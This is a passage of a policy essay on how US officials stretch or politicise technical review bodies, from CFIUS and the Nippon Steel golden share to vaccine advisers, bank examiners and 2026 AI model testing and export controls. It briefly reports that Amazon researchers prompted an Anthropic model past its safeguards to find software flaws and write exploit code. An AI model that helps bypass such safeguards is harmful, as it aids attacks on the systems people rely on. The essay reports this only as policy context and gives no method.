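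Most of the conditions that CFIUS describes suit a security review. They may require a company to keep foreign staff away from certain technology, separate its computer networks or appoint a government-approved security officer. Others require a company to keep certain facilities in the United States or guarantee supplies to the government. These can also serve security, but they are closer to industrial policy.

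The committee can obtain such terms because buyers lose money when a deal is delayed or blocked. Suppose a buyer expects to gain $400 million from a takeover, and believes that refusing a condition would add a 10 percent risk of a block and cause a delay costing $20 million. Refusing would then cost it about $60 million on average (10 percent of $400 million, plus $20 million), so it will accept any condition that costs less than that, whether or not the condition makes the country safer. The condition might be a separate computer network or a new factory in a state the president hopes to win.

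The statute requires conditions to address a security risk that "arises as a result of the covered transaction", so officials may not use a merger to fix problems that existed before it. But officials define the risk themselves, the law keeps companies' filings confidential, and a company that has just won approval has little reason to complain about the conditions.

The timing rules also favour the committee. A review can take 45 days and an investigation another 45, but companies usually talk to officials before they file, when no deadline applies, and refiling resets the deadlines. Under a 2024 rule, CFIUS can give a company as little as three business days to respond to proposed terms, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review* (2026). Filing is mostly voluntary, but a company that doesn't file can face a review at any time.

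In 2006 CFIUS used a negotiated agreement to widen its own power. Until then, companies had treated its clearance as final. To buy Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, the French company Alcatel had to accept a clause that let CFIUS reopen the case and overturn its approval if the companies materially broke the terms. American and international business groups objected. The clause was scope creep because Congress, which wrote the committee's charter, had not voted to make approvals reversible. The statute now provides for such reviews.

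### What Ralls corrected

A company can challenge its treatment in court, but only one case has produced a binding ruling on the limits of the president's power. In March 2012 Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, bought four wind farm projects in Oregon. According to Judge Karen Henderson's 2014 opinion in *Ralls Corporation v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States*, one site lay inside restricted Navy airspace and the others within seven miles of it. CFIUS ordered Ralls to stop building and keep off the sites. In September President Obama ordered it to sell the projects within 90 days.

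Neither CFIUS nor the president told Ralls what the threat was or what evidence they had. Ralls pointed out that the area already had many foreign-made turbines, and the government's lawyers conceded that some near the airspace were foreign-owned. The statute bars courts from reviewing the president's findings and his decision to block a deal.

The federal appeals court in Washington nevertheless ruled for Ralls in July 2014. It held that the bar on judicial review covers the president's decision but not the process leading up to it (Ropes & Gray, 2014). The government has to tell an affected company about the action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it respond.

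The ruling helps companies correct mistakes. If a file wrongly lists a company as state-owned, the company can now say so before the president decides. But the ruling gives companies no way to argue in court that a threat is trivial, or that officials are using security as a pretext. The two sides settled in 2015, so no court decided whether the wind farms were dangerous.

Courts can in principle review the terms of a negotiated agreement. But *Tools of Statecraft* (2026), a Harvard Law Review comment that defends the steel deal described below, concedes that such a challenge would have little chance, because judges would measure the terms against a security concern that the executive branch itself defined. The companies would also have to sue over terms they had signed.

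### TikTok

The TikTok case began when its Chinese owner, ByteDance, bought the video app Musical.ly in 2017. CFIUS reviewed the purchase afterwards, and in August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance to sell its American business. The fear was that the Chinese government could obtain Americans' personal data, a risk that Congress had added to the committee's work two years earlier.

Trump also wanted the Treasury to receive a large part of the sale price. This term was unrelated to the security risk, because a payment to the Treasury would not have protected anyone's data. The law stopped him, and he later acknowledged that government lawyers had told him he could not demand the payment.

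The government never enforced the 2020 order. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and a year after the ruling a joint venture with majority American ownership took over TikTok's American business. The demand for a sale therefore rested in the end on a public vote in Congress.

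### Nippon Steel and the golden share

In December 2023 Japan's Nippon Steel offered $55 a share for U.S. Steel, about 40 percent above the market price. An American competitor, Cleveland-Cliffs, had offered $35. The steelworkers' union opposed the sale, and so did President Biden, Vice President Harris and Donald Trump during the 2024 election year. CFIUS found a threat to national security but could not agree on whether conditions on the sale would remove it. Biden blocked the deal in January 2025. The companies sued, arguing that he had made up his mind before the committee investigated.

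After taking office, Trump ordered a new review, and in June 2025 he cleared the purchase on condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. The agreement's text is not public, but Nippon Steel has disclosed the main terms. It will invest $11 billion in U.S. Steel, keep the company incorporated in the United States and maintain its production capacity there. Americans will fill key management posts.

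The government also received a golden share, which carries control rights but no financial return. These rights have no expiry date and let the government appoint one independent director and veto a move of the headquarters, transfers of jobs abroad, purchases of competing businesses, and the closure or idling of existing plants. According to Fortune (2025), other countries have used golden shares to keep control of companies, but the US government had never held one. U.S. Steel had to issue the share to the president or a person he designates, according to the law firm Weil. Trump said, "We have a golden share, which I control," but worried about how future presidents might use it, according to InkFreeNews' *Trump Allows Nippon-US Steel Deal, Under National Security Conditions* (2025).

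The government used its veto within months. In September 2025 U.S. Steel announced that it would close its steelworks in Granite City, Illinois, which employed 800 people. The administration refused to allow it, and the company kept the plant open.

A simple way to judge each term is to ask whether the danger it addresses would exist under an American owner. A Japanese parent might stop U.S. Steel from seeking tariffs on Japanese steel, so the promise not to interfere in its trade complaints responds to foreign ownership, although the interest it protects is mainly commercial. The rule on American managers is a standard CFIUS term. The $11 billion investment fails the test because no American owner had a duty to make it. The veto over Granite City also fails, because Cleveland-Cliffs could have bought the company without CFIUS review and then closed the plant.

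By this measure, the investment pledge and the closure veto are scope creep, even though Trump announced them proudly and they may be lawful. Congress chartered the committee to deal with risks that a foreign purchase creates, but the committee helped the president secure jobs and investment in a politically important industry. Three candidates opposed the deal in 2024, which also suggests politicisation by both parties.

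### When dependence is a security risk

Defenders of the golden share have a serious case. A country that cannot make its own steel may struggle to build warships if its suppliers cut it off, and a foreign owner could gradually replace American production with imports without breaking any law. In 2025 Chinese limits on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets, interrupted production at some Western car factories. From the start, the factors Congress listed for reviewers to consider have included the capacity of domestic industry to meet defence needs.

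*Tools of Statecraft* adds that the companies agreed to the terms and could have abandoned the deal, and that CFIUS had imposed many similar terms before. It also argues that a golden share is more flexible than a fixed rule, because a company that wants to close a plant can try to persuade the government to allow it, whereas an ordinary agreement might forbid the closure outright.

The flexibility benefits officials at least as much as the company, since officials can grant or refuse each request for reasons they need not publish. The argument from consent is also weak when one side controls the other's approval. Some critics fear the share will be misused, and others fear it will deter foreign investors. The political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman, however, has argued that the government has fairly weak options for enforcing the share.

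The argument about dependence is stronger, but it needs evidence in each case. Officials would have to show that the military relies on a product, that few other suppliers exist and that the new owner has a reason to cut production. If Granite City makes a type of steel that the Navy cannot easily get elsewhere, the veto is a security measure. The public cannot tell whether it does, because the government has not released its analysis. The whole arrangement appears in the committee's annual report as one agreement, without the company's name.

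Dechert expects golden shares could become relevant to other politically sensitive purchases. The government is also enforcing its decisions more firmly. In February 2026 the Justice Department went to court for the first time to enforce a presidential block, against the Chinese owner of Jupiter Systems, an American maker of audiovisual equipment. In May the judge put a receiver in control of the company, according to the Congressional Research Service.

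### Who gets a new AI model first

The Treasury secretary, who chairs CFIUS, is also one of three cabinet members whom President Trump told to design a system for early access to AI models. Under his June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, developers may volunteer to show the government their most capable models before release. It covers models whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. Developers may then work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get early access.

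Early access is worth a lot of money. With a six-week head start on a model that finds software flaws, a cybersecurity company can check its customers' systems before its competitor does, build the model into its products and approach the competitor's clients with a list of weaknesses. A bank with early access could repair its software before criminals got an equally capable model, while a rival bank would have less time. Officials who help choose the partners therefore also help choose which companies gain this advantage.

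However, someone has to choose who gets a strong hacking model first, because releasing it to everyone at once gives attackers access as early as hospitals and power companies. A developer that chooses by itself may favour its largest customers, while government cyber experts know more about which networks the country depends on. Another part of the order directs officials to make security tools, including such models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which are not the most lucrative customers.

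The weakness is in how officials are to choose. The order gives them two aims, secure innovation and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but no criteria for comparing candidates and no duty to publish the list. A company they passed over could not sue for breach of the order, because it creates no rights enforceable in court. A law firm's commentary published by Mondaq advises operators of critical infrastructure to consider engaging early with the agencies to "position themselves for trusted-partner designation". Companies that follow this advice will be lobbying for a commercial benefit, even if their main concern is security.

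The president gave officials this role openly, by writing a charter that states plainly what they may do. The role would become scope creep if officials chose partners for other reasons, such as to reward a company that had built a factory at the president's request. Publishing the selection criteria and the partners' names, with a delay where secrecy requires it, would make that easier to detect.

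Developers can refuse to take part, so officials have less leverage over them than CFIUS has over a foreign buyer. But the Mondaq commentary suggests that participation may be nearly compulsory in practice, because staying out could hurt developers' reputations and invite national security scrutiny. Such scrutiny was a plausible risk in the month when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic.

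A formal power to delay approval would give the government much more leverage over AI developers than over steel companies. Nippon Steel waited 18 months for approval to buy U.S. Steel and still wanted the company. An AI model delayed that long would no longer count as a frontier model under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which allows a lag of at most a year. Its developer would probably accept almost any term to avoid the wait, including giving the government cheap access or promising to build data centres in particular places.

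### Comparing models and owning their makers

The government also influences the AI market by publishing comparisons of American and foreign models, such as CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek. This is open policy rather than scope creep, because the officials who ordered the comparisons also control CAISI's charter. But here testing is close to industrial policy. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the DeepSeek results to promote American AI. He also publicised the terms of the golden share and explained on television how the government had stopped the closure of Granite City.

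The government has so far only discussed owning part of the AI companies. On June 5, 2026, Trump said that the administration would "look into" ways for the public to do so (Buntz, 2026, *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). The news site NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies about the government buying shares. Days earlier, Senator Bernie Sanders had announced a bill for a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in shares, on the largest AI companies, naming OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The nearest precedent is the roughly 10 percent stake the government took in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025.

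Whether a stake would be scope creep depends on how the government got it. If Congress passed the Sanders bill, the expansion would be legislated, however radical. Buying shares with money that Congress had approved for the purpose would also be open policy. But if officials obtained shares in return for clearing a model or lifting an export control, they would be using a security review to get something it was not created to provide, as happened with U.S. Steel.

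Any of these routes would make the testers' work harder to trust. The AI critic Gary Marcus predicted that nobody abroad would rely on an American AI company that the US government partly owned, and compared that distrust to how Americans regard China's Huawei. A foreign buyer could also reasonably doubt a good grade from CAISI, even if the testing had been flawless, because CAISI would be grading products whose success made its own government richer.

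## Political control of technical reviewers

Officials who want a particular answer from a technical review body can pursue it without changing its charter. They can replace the reviewers, or bypass them and make the decision elsewhere. They can also use leverage, pressing a company with a power meant for another purpose, such as bank supervision or export control, to get something the review body cannot demand. Any of these can be politicisation.

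Officials can also have good reasons to intervene. They may dismiss advisers who are incompetent, bypass a committee because a decision is too urgent, or have two regulators act against a company because it broke two laws. Whether an intervention is politicisation therefore depends mostly on officials' reasons, which they seldom put in writing.

### The vaccine committee

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) on who should get which vaccines. It cannot ban a vaccine, but most private insurers must cover, at no charge to patients, the vaccines that the CDC recommends on its advice. Its votes also determine which vaccines a federal programme buys for about half of American children.

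On May 27, 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. announced in a video that the CDC would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. The CDC's Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices had not voted on the change and was due to meet four weeks later. On June 9 Kennedy dismissed all 17 of its members, and two days later he named eight replacements, one of whom withdrew before the new committee first met.

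Kennedy said that the old committee had too many conflicts of interest and that only a "clean sweep" would restore public trust. His department added that the Biden administration had appointed all 17 members and that, without the dismissals, President Trump could not have appointed a majority until 2028. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern, since some vaccine experts receive research money from manufacturers, but they would justify removing only the members who had them. The argument about a majority would justify dismissing any committee that a new president inherits.

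The committee's advice changed quickly under its new members, although its charter stayed the same. In June 2025 they voted against flu vaccines containing thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative, although CDC scientists had found no evidence that it harmed patients. In December the committee voted 8 to 3 to stop recommending a hepatitis B shot at birth for every baby.

The public now has to work out whether a committee vote reflects the evidence or Kennedy's choice of members. His defenders can reply that a secretary who answers to an elected president may choose his advisers, and that experts disagree. In January 2026 the CDC also cut from 17 to 11 the number of diseases it recommends vaccinating every child against, without a vote by even the new committee. In March a federal judge in Boston suspended that change and most of Kennedy's appointments, finding that he had probably violated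 a law that requires advisory committees to have balanced membership.

Officials can also remove reviewers without replacing them. In April 2026 the White House dismissed every member of the board that oversees the National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of basic research outside medicine. Times Higher Education's *National Science Foundation's future in doubt after board cull* (2026) reported that the dismissals left the foundation with no board, director or deputy director, and that the White House gave no reason for three days.

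### Reputational risk in bank supervision

Bank examiners are government employees who inspect banks' loans, finances and management. From the 1990s, American examiners also considered reputational risk, the danger that bad publicity would cost a bank money or customers. This is reasonable, because a bank can collapse within days if depositors lose confidence in it. But almost any customer offends somebody, so an examiner can raise the concern about nearly any account.

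Suppose a bank earns $40,000 a year from handling payments for a payday lender, which makes small, expensive loans that last until the borrower's next payday. An examiner writes that the account creates reputational risk and asks what the managers plan to do about it. A proper answer would cost $60,000 in staff and lawyers' time, and a bad rating could hold up the bank's plans to open branches, so the bank closes the account. The examiner has not ordered anything, and because examination reports are confidential, the lender may never learn why it lost its bank.

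#### Operation Choke Point

In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, an investigation of banks that processed payments for fraudulent merchants. The department issued more than 50 subpoenas to banks and payment companies. In January 2014 Four Oaks Bank in North Carolina agreed to pay $1.2 million to settle claims that it had ignored signs of fraud.

Republicans in Congress and the payday lending industry accused the government of using the investigation to cut off legal businesses that officials disliked. Their best evidence came from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks. In 2011 the FDIC had published a list of merchant types it associated with high-risk activity. The list included both Ponzi schemes and legal trades such as firearms, ammunition and coin dealing. In emails that House investigators published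 in 2014, a senior FDIC official also expressed contempt for payday lending.

Officials replied that they were pursuing fraud, and that banks dropped risky customers for their own commercial reasons. The FDIC's inspector general largely accepted this in 2015. The review found that the agency had played an inconsequential part in the Justice Department's operation, and found no evidence that it had used the list to target banks. But it also found that the list had led some bankers to believe the FDIC discouraged them from serving those customers, and that some officials had pressed banks over payday lending.

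In 2014 the FDIC withdrew its list of merchant categories associated with higher-risk activity. In 2017 the Justice Department under President Trump called Operation Choke Point misguided and confirmed that it was over. In 2019 the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders, acknowledging that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies but paying the lenders nothing.

The dispute resumed over cryptocurrency. Letters the FDIC released in 2025 showed that in 2022 and 2023 its staff had asked many banks to pause crypto business or not expand it. Crypto companies saw this as a second Choke Point. Supervisors had a stronger case than they had against payday lenders, because Silvergate, a bank that specialised in crypto companies, collapsed in March 2023 after those customers withdrew most of their deposits.

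The evidence fits occasional pressure by some officials better than a coordinated campaign, but nobody can say how often it happened, because examinations are confidential and this hides evidence against either explanation. Examiners did not need the concept of reputational risk to act on the serious cases, since they already assess fraud, legal liability and sudden withdrawals under other names.

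#### NRA v. Vullo

*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, the head of New York's bank and insurance regulator, who was accused of using reputational risk against a political opponent. Her agency was investigating insurance that the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights lobby, offered its members. Some of the policies illegally covered intentional criminal acts. After a gunman killed 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, in February 2018, Vullo met executives from the insurer Lloyd's and, according to the NRA, offered to go easy on unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. In April she sent letters urging insurers and banks to consider the reputational risks of doing business with the NRA.

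The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NRA. The case was at an early stage, so the justices had to assume that the NRA's account was true, and on that account Vullo had coerced companies into punishing the NRA for its views. To separate persuasion from coercion, the Court considered the official's words, tone and regulatory authority, whether the listener perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences for refusing. Some of the insurance was illegal, but that did not excuse Vullo. A regulator may enforce the law against an insurer but may not offer it leniency in exchange for helping to silence a third party.

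The NRA's gain from the judgment was limited. In July 2025 a federal appeals court held that Vullo could not be personally liable, because the law in 2018 had not been clear enough for an official to know that such conduct was unlawful.

#### Removing the concept

In March 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, told its examiners to stop considering reputational risk. The FDIC announced similar plans that month, and the Federal Reserve followed in June. In August Trump ordered regulators to remove the concept from their guidance, and in October the Comptroller's office and the FDIC proposed a rule that would forbid examiners to criticise a bank for reputational risk.

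Removing a concept that examiners could apply to any customer narrows the harms that bank supervisors consider, much as Britain narrowed the AI Security Institute's remit by removing bias from it. But Trump's order also told regulators to look for banks that had closed accounts for political or religious reasons, and to fine them where appropriate. A bank may now keep a doubtful customer's account to avoid trouble with the same regulators who once made it nervous about having such customers.

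### Control over AI testing in spring 2026

The US government used all three methods on AI testing within about three months in 2026. It began with the director of CAISI.

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the office. He was out after four days. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still going through onboarding, and that a Commerce official told the Daily Signal the department had decided to go in a different direction. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had Burns removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

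A former Anthropic employee would have had a conflict of interest in grading Anthropic's models, and an administration could reasonably worry about that, but the usual remedy is to keep the person out of decisions about the former employer. Paul Christiano, CAISI's head of AI safety, kept his job there although he had led alignment work at OpenAI. The new director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, so the department did not pick an unqualified loyalist.

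In May the department removed a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and gave no explanation, according to Transformer.

#### Voluntary review under Executive Order 14409

The White House was considering a formal government role in vetting new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that Anthropic's Mythos, which could find software flaws very quickly, had alarmed officials who had spent a year dismantling AI safety rules. Some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but not the power to block their release.

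Trump's order of June 2 largely took that approach. Under Section 3(b), a developer may ask the government whether a model's hacking ability makes it a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a publication of the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

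Under the White House order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The commerce secretary has a consulting role, through NIST's director. The order does not mention CAISI, which had been testing frontier models for the government since the Biden administration, so that office has no guaranteed part in the new system. There is a technical case for choosing the NSA, because it has deep expertise in hacking. But a developer that disagrees with the agency will have a hard time arguing, because the order sets no deadline for an answer, defines no public standard and requires assessments to be shared only "as appropriate".

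Section 3(c), a rule of construction meant to reassure companies, provides that nothing in the section "shall be construed to authorize" compulsory licensing, preclearance or permits for new AI models.

#### The halt to published evaluations

By June 9, White House officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments until the government had implemented the order. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of those officials. Companies would still submit models, but most results would stay secret.

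Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed report on how a model breaks into networks could help attackers. But CAISI had already been publishing general results without instructions for carrying out attacks. In a letter to Cairncross and the White House science adviser, Senator Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Budd 2026, *CAISI Letter*). He argued, among other things, that businesses had learned from the reports about security flaws in Chinese models.

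The halt had exceptions, such as CAISI's July assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.2. FedScoop reported that Scale AI also published DualChem in October, but a partner's benchmark is a poor substitute for the government's own findings about particular models. If officials allow reports on Chinese products and hold back those on American ones, the published reports will be accurate but one-sided.

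### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and was available to the public, while Mythos had fewer and went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and Anthropic switched off both models that evening.

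Lutnick's letter to Anthropic required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use the models "until further notice", and threatened civil and criminal penalties. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary.

Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before its release. CAISI had apparently tested the model days before the letter. Voluntary testing did not protect the company from action by a different office in CAISI's department.

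#### What an "is-informed" letter does

Most American products can leave the country without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, keeps a list of sensitive items that need a licence for certain destinations. An exporter also needs a licence for unlisted items if it knows they will be used for certain restricted purposes, such as a missile programme.

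Exporters often do not know what a buyer will do with a product, so the regulations let the bureau send a company an "is-informed" letter to notify it that particular sales carry an unacceptable risk. From then on, the company needs a licence for those sales. The bureau does not have to publish a draft, invite comments or make the letter public, and the letter can take effect the same day. In April 2025, the government used this power to require a licence for Nvidia's H20 chips, which the company had designed for sale to China.

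According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used such letters fairly regularly for semiconductors bound for China, often before publishing a broader rule. The letter to Anthropic was unprecedented in its breadth. An ordinary letter concerns particular buyers or countries, whereas this one covered every foreign national. It applied even to those inside the United States, because sharing controlled technology with a foreigner counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country.

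The letter rested on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on items that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

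The law firm found that the risk to military intelligence had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but that the legal reasoning was new in several ways. The department had never treated an AI model, rather than its weights (the numbers that training produces) or source code, as controlled technology. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export. The bureau had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the bureau lacked that power.

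If the advisory opinions are right, the letter was scope creep, because the department extended export controls from things that leave the country to services that people use remotely, without a new vote in Congress. If the department is right, the 2018 act was already broad enough, and the letter applied an old purpose to a new product. Even then, the remedy was far wider than the stated danger, since it locked out users such as a Canadian accountant, which a law about Chinese and Russian intelligence services does not obviously justify.

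#### Why Section 3(c) did not prevent it

The letter imposed something very close to the compulsory licence that Section 3(c) had disclaimed ten days earlier, but the two do not conflict legally. The clause covers only what "this section" authorises. It stops officials from citing Section 3 as authority for licensing but does not forbid licensing on another basis. The Commerce Department relied on the 2018 act.

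Section 5(a) of the same order preserves the authority that existing laws give to departments, and Section 5(c) states that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. Even if the letter had contradicted the order, Anthropic could not have sued on that ground. WSGR Data Advisor had pointed out that the clause "does not speak to export controls", and that a model with strong enough hacking skills to be covered by the order was a good candidate for them.

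A president could write a stronger clause that forbids every department from licensing AI models under any law, but could also revoke it at any time.

#### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable. On June 23 it sued the government, asking a federal court to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the company argued the department had exceeded the export control statute, among other laws. The 2018 act exempts export control decisions from the general law on judicial review, so a challenger has to show that the department acted entirely outside its powers or violated the Constitution. The government lifted the controls a week after the suit began, which probably removed most of the reason for a ruling.

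#### How the controls ended

On June 26 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but not for Fable 5. On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models, citing the bureau's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by them, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

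Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic agreed, as a condition of the withdrawal, to detect and address security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if circumstances changed or the company broke its promises.

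In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic also promises to give the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to assign its own technical staff to help test them. It will set aside significant computing power for government research as well. Anthropic presents these commitments as an extension of nearly two years of cooperation.

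Anthropic's promises to detect misuse and report attacks directly address the fear that foreign spies might use Fable. Its promises about future models, staff and computing power go beyond what was needed to fix one flaw. Lutnick's letter did not require all of them, but Anthropic made them when its two best models had been offline for 18 days and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. After that, other developers had reason to doubt that pre-release review was entirely voluntary.

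### Security flaw or retaliation

The government's concern was real, at least at first. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable into finding several software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case the model wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had little reason to invent a problem. Anthropic itself had argued that Mythos was too dangerous to release widely, and if Fable's safeguards failed badly, the public would have access to a model much like it. Officials who heard on a Friday that the safeguards might have failed this way could not wait for a public rule.

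Anthropic disputes how serious the bypass was. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models tested on the exploit reproduced it, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The reported technique therefore gave an attacker nothing new. Anthropic also warned that applying the same standard to everyone would halt releases across the industry, since every safeguard can be bypassed in some way. The company has an obvious interest in these findings, and reproducing one demonstration does not show what the technique might have achieved with more effort. But Anthropic named the models it tested, so others could check the claim.

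The breadth of the controls is harder to explain as a response to a flaw. The bypass concerned Fable's safeguards, yet the letter also covered Mythos, which only vetted organisations could use. It barred British and Canadian users as well as Chinese ones. The government did not restrict GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model that Axios had described in May as matching Mythos and that found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests.

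The theory that the government was punishing Anthropic rests mainly on events before June. The company had refused Pentagon contract terms that would have let the military use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its models, and the Pentagon soon declared the company a supply chain risk. Kahn (2026) recounts in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that two influential technology officials, David Sacks and Emil Michael, had publicly attacked Anthropic. Sacks, who had since left his post as AI adviser, had accused it of being "woke".

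Anthropic sued over the supply chain designation. Groups with quite different politics supported the company, including the Cato Institute and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which both joined EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026). On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. She found that officials had wanted to make "a public example" of the company and had no articulable basis for thinking it would sabotage its models, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*. A narrower case on another designation was still pending in Washington at the time.

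Lin's ruling shows that parts of the administration were willing to retaliate, but it concerned the Pentagon's measures, not the Commerce Department's letter. Other evidence suggests the letter was not retaliation. In May the White House was preparing guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use new Anthropic models. In June, according to Transformer, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles pushed the Commerce Department to restore access. The government also asked OpenAI, which was in much better standing with the Pentagon than Anthropic, to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained that the process wasn't optimal.

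The harshness may also have a less sinister explanation. Anthropic had publicly warned for months that Mythos was dangerous, and one security researcher told Kahn's readers that a company that describes its product as a munition will eventually find a government that believes it. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the cause was a campaign against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness, and called the decision "cartoonish" either way.

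The legal test for retaliation allows for more than one motive. A company has to show that its speech was a substantial reason for the government's action, but the government can still win by proving that it would have done the same without that speech. The question is therefore whether a company on good terms with the White House would have received the same letter over the same bypass. The treatment of GPT-5.6 suggests that such a company would have faced some restriction. But OpenAI agreed to a gradual launch before release, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after its model had been on the market for three days.

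Most plausibly, a security scare prompted the letter, while hostility to Anthropic may have made officials readier to choose a drastic response. The public record cannot confirm the role of hostility, because the government has not published the letter or explained its reasons in detail, and CAISI's findings from the days before June 12 are also secret. If CAISI found the bypass minor, retaliation would be a much more plausible explanation, and if it found the bypass serious, Anthropic's objections would look much weaker. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers later judged both the old and the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong", which fits better with a minor bypass, but that is the company's summary of their view.

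CAISI's absence from the decision matters regardless of the motive. Transformer describes a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders in which CAISI's technical work had little influence. Fall, CAISI's director, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical capabilities and later held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but the decision-makers did not have to consider his office's findings.

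### After the controls

Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would also serve as acting director of CAISI. The office's last two directors had together served for a few months.

On August 4 the White House went over the draft framework for voluntary review with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that it had no plans to publish the document. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that the country could not regulate such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules". Officials finalised the framework that month, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. Keeping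 the test questions secret protects the tests, but outsiders cannot see whether officials treat companies alike when the procedure is also secret.

At the end of September Trump hosted AI executives at the White House and announced a voluntary accord under which the companies would largely police themselves. On October 4 he created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal work on AI. It reports to Trump and Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include Michael, the Pentagon technology chief who had attacked Anthropic, and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which had proposed treating undisclosed ideological bias in chatbots as deception.

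The task force does not test models, and a president needs a way to coordinate departments when they pursue conflicting aims, as they did in June. Trump described the task force's purpose as keeping America in the lead and protecting the interests of all Americans. If an evaluation shows that a leading American model is unsafe, the task force's members will have to choose between those two goals.

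The White House asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. Critics told ABC News that this could let officials alter or mute the office's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and money, which it badly needs. An informal reporting line is worrying mainly because it leaves few records. If a White House aide asks for a softer sentence in an unpublished draft, outsiders can't compare the versions. Members of Congress began asking in August why the office's reports had stopped. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give the office more money and support.

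## Limits on purpose and power written into statutes

White House officials could halt CAISI's reports in 2026 without breaking a statute, because no statute sets out what the office is for. Most older technical bodies have such a statute, and legislators have often used it to set limits. They have forbidden particular acts, withheld money, given a body power to find facts but not to act on them, and protected its leaders from dismissal. These limits work only if someone can notice a breach and act on it.

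### The FDA and cigarettes

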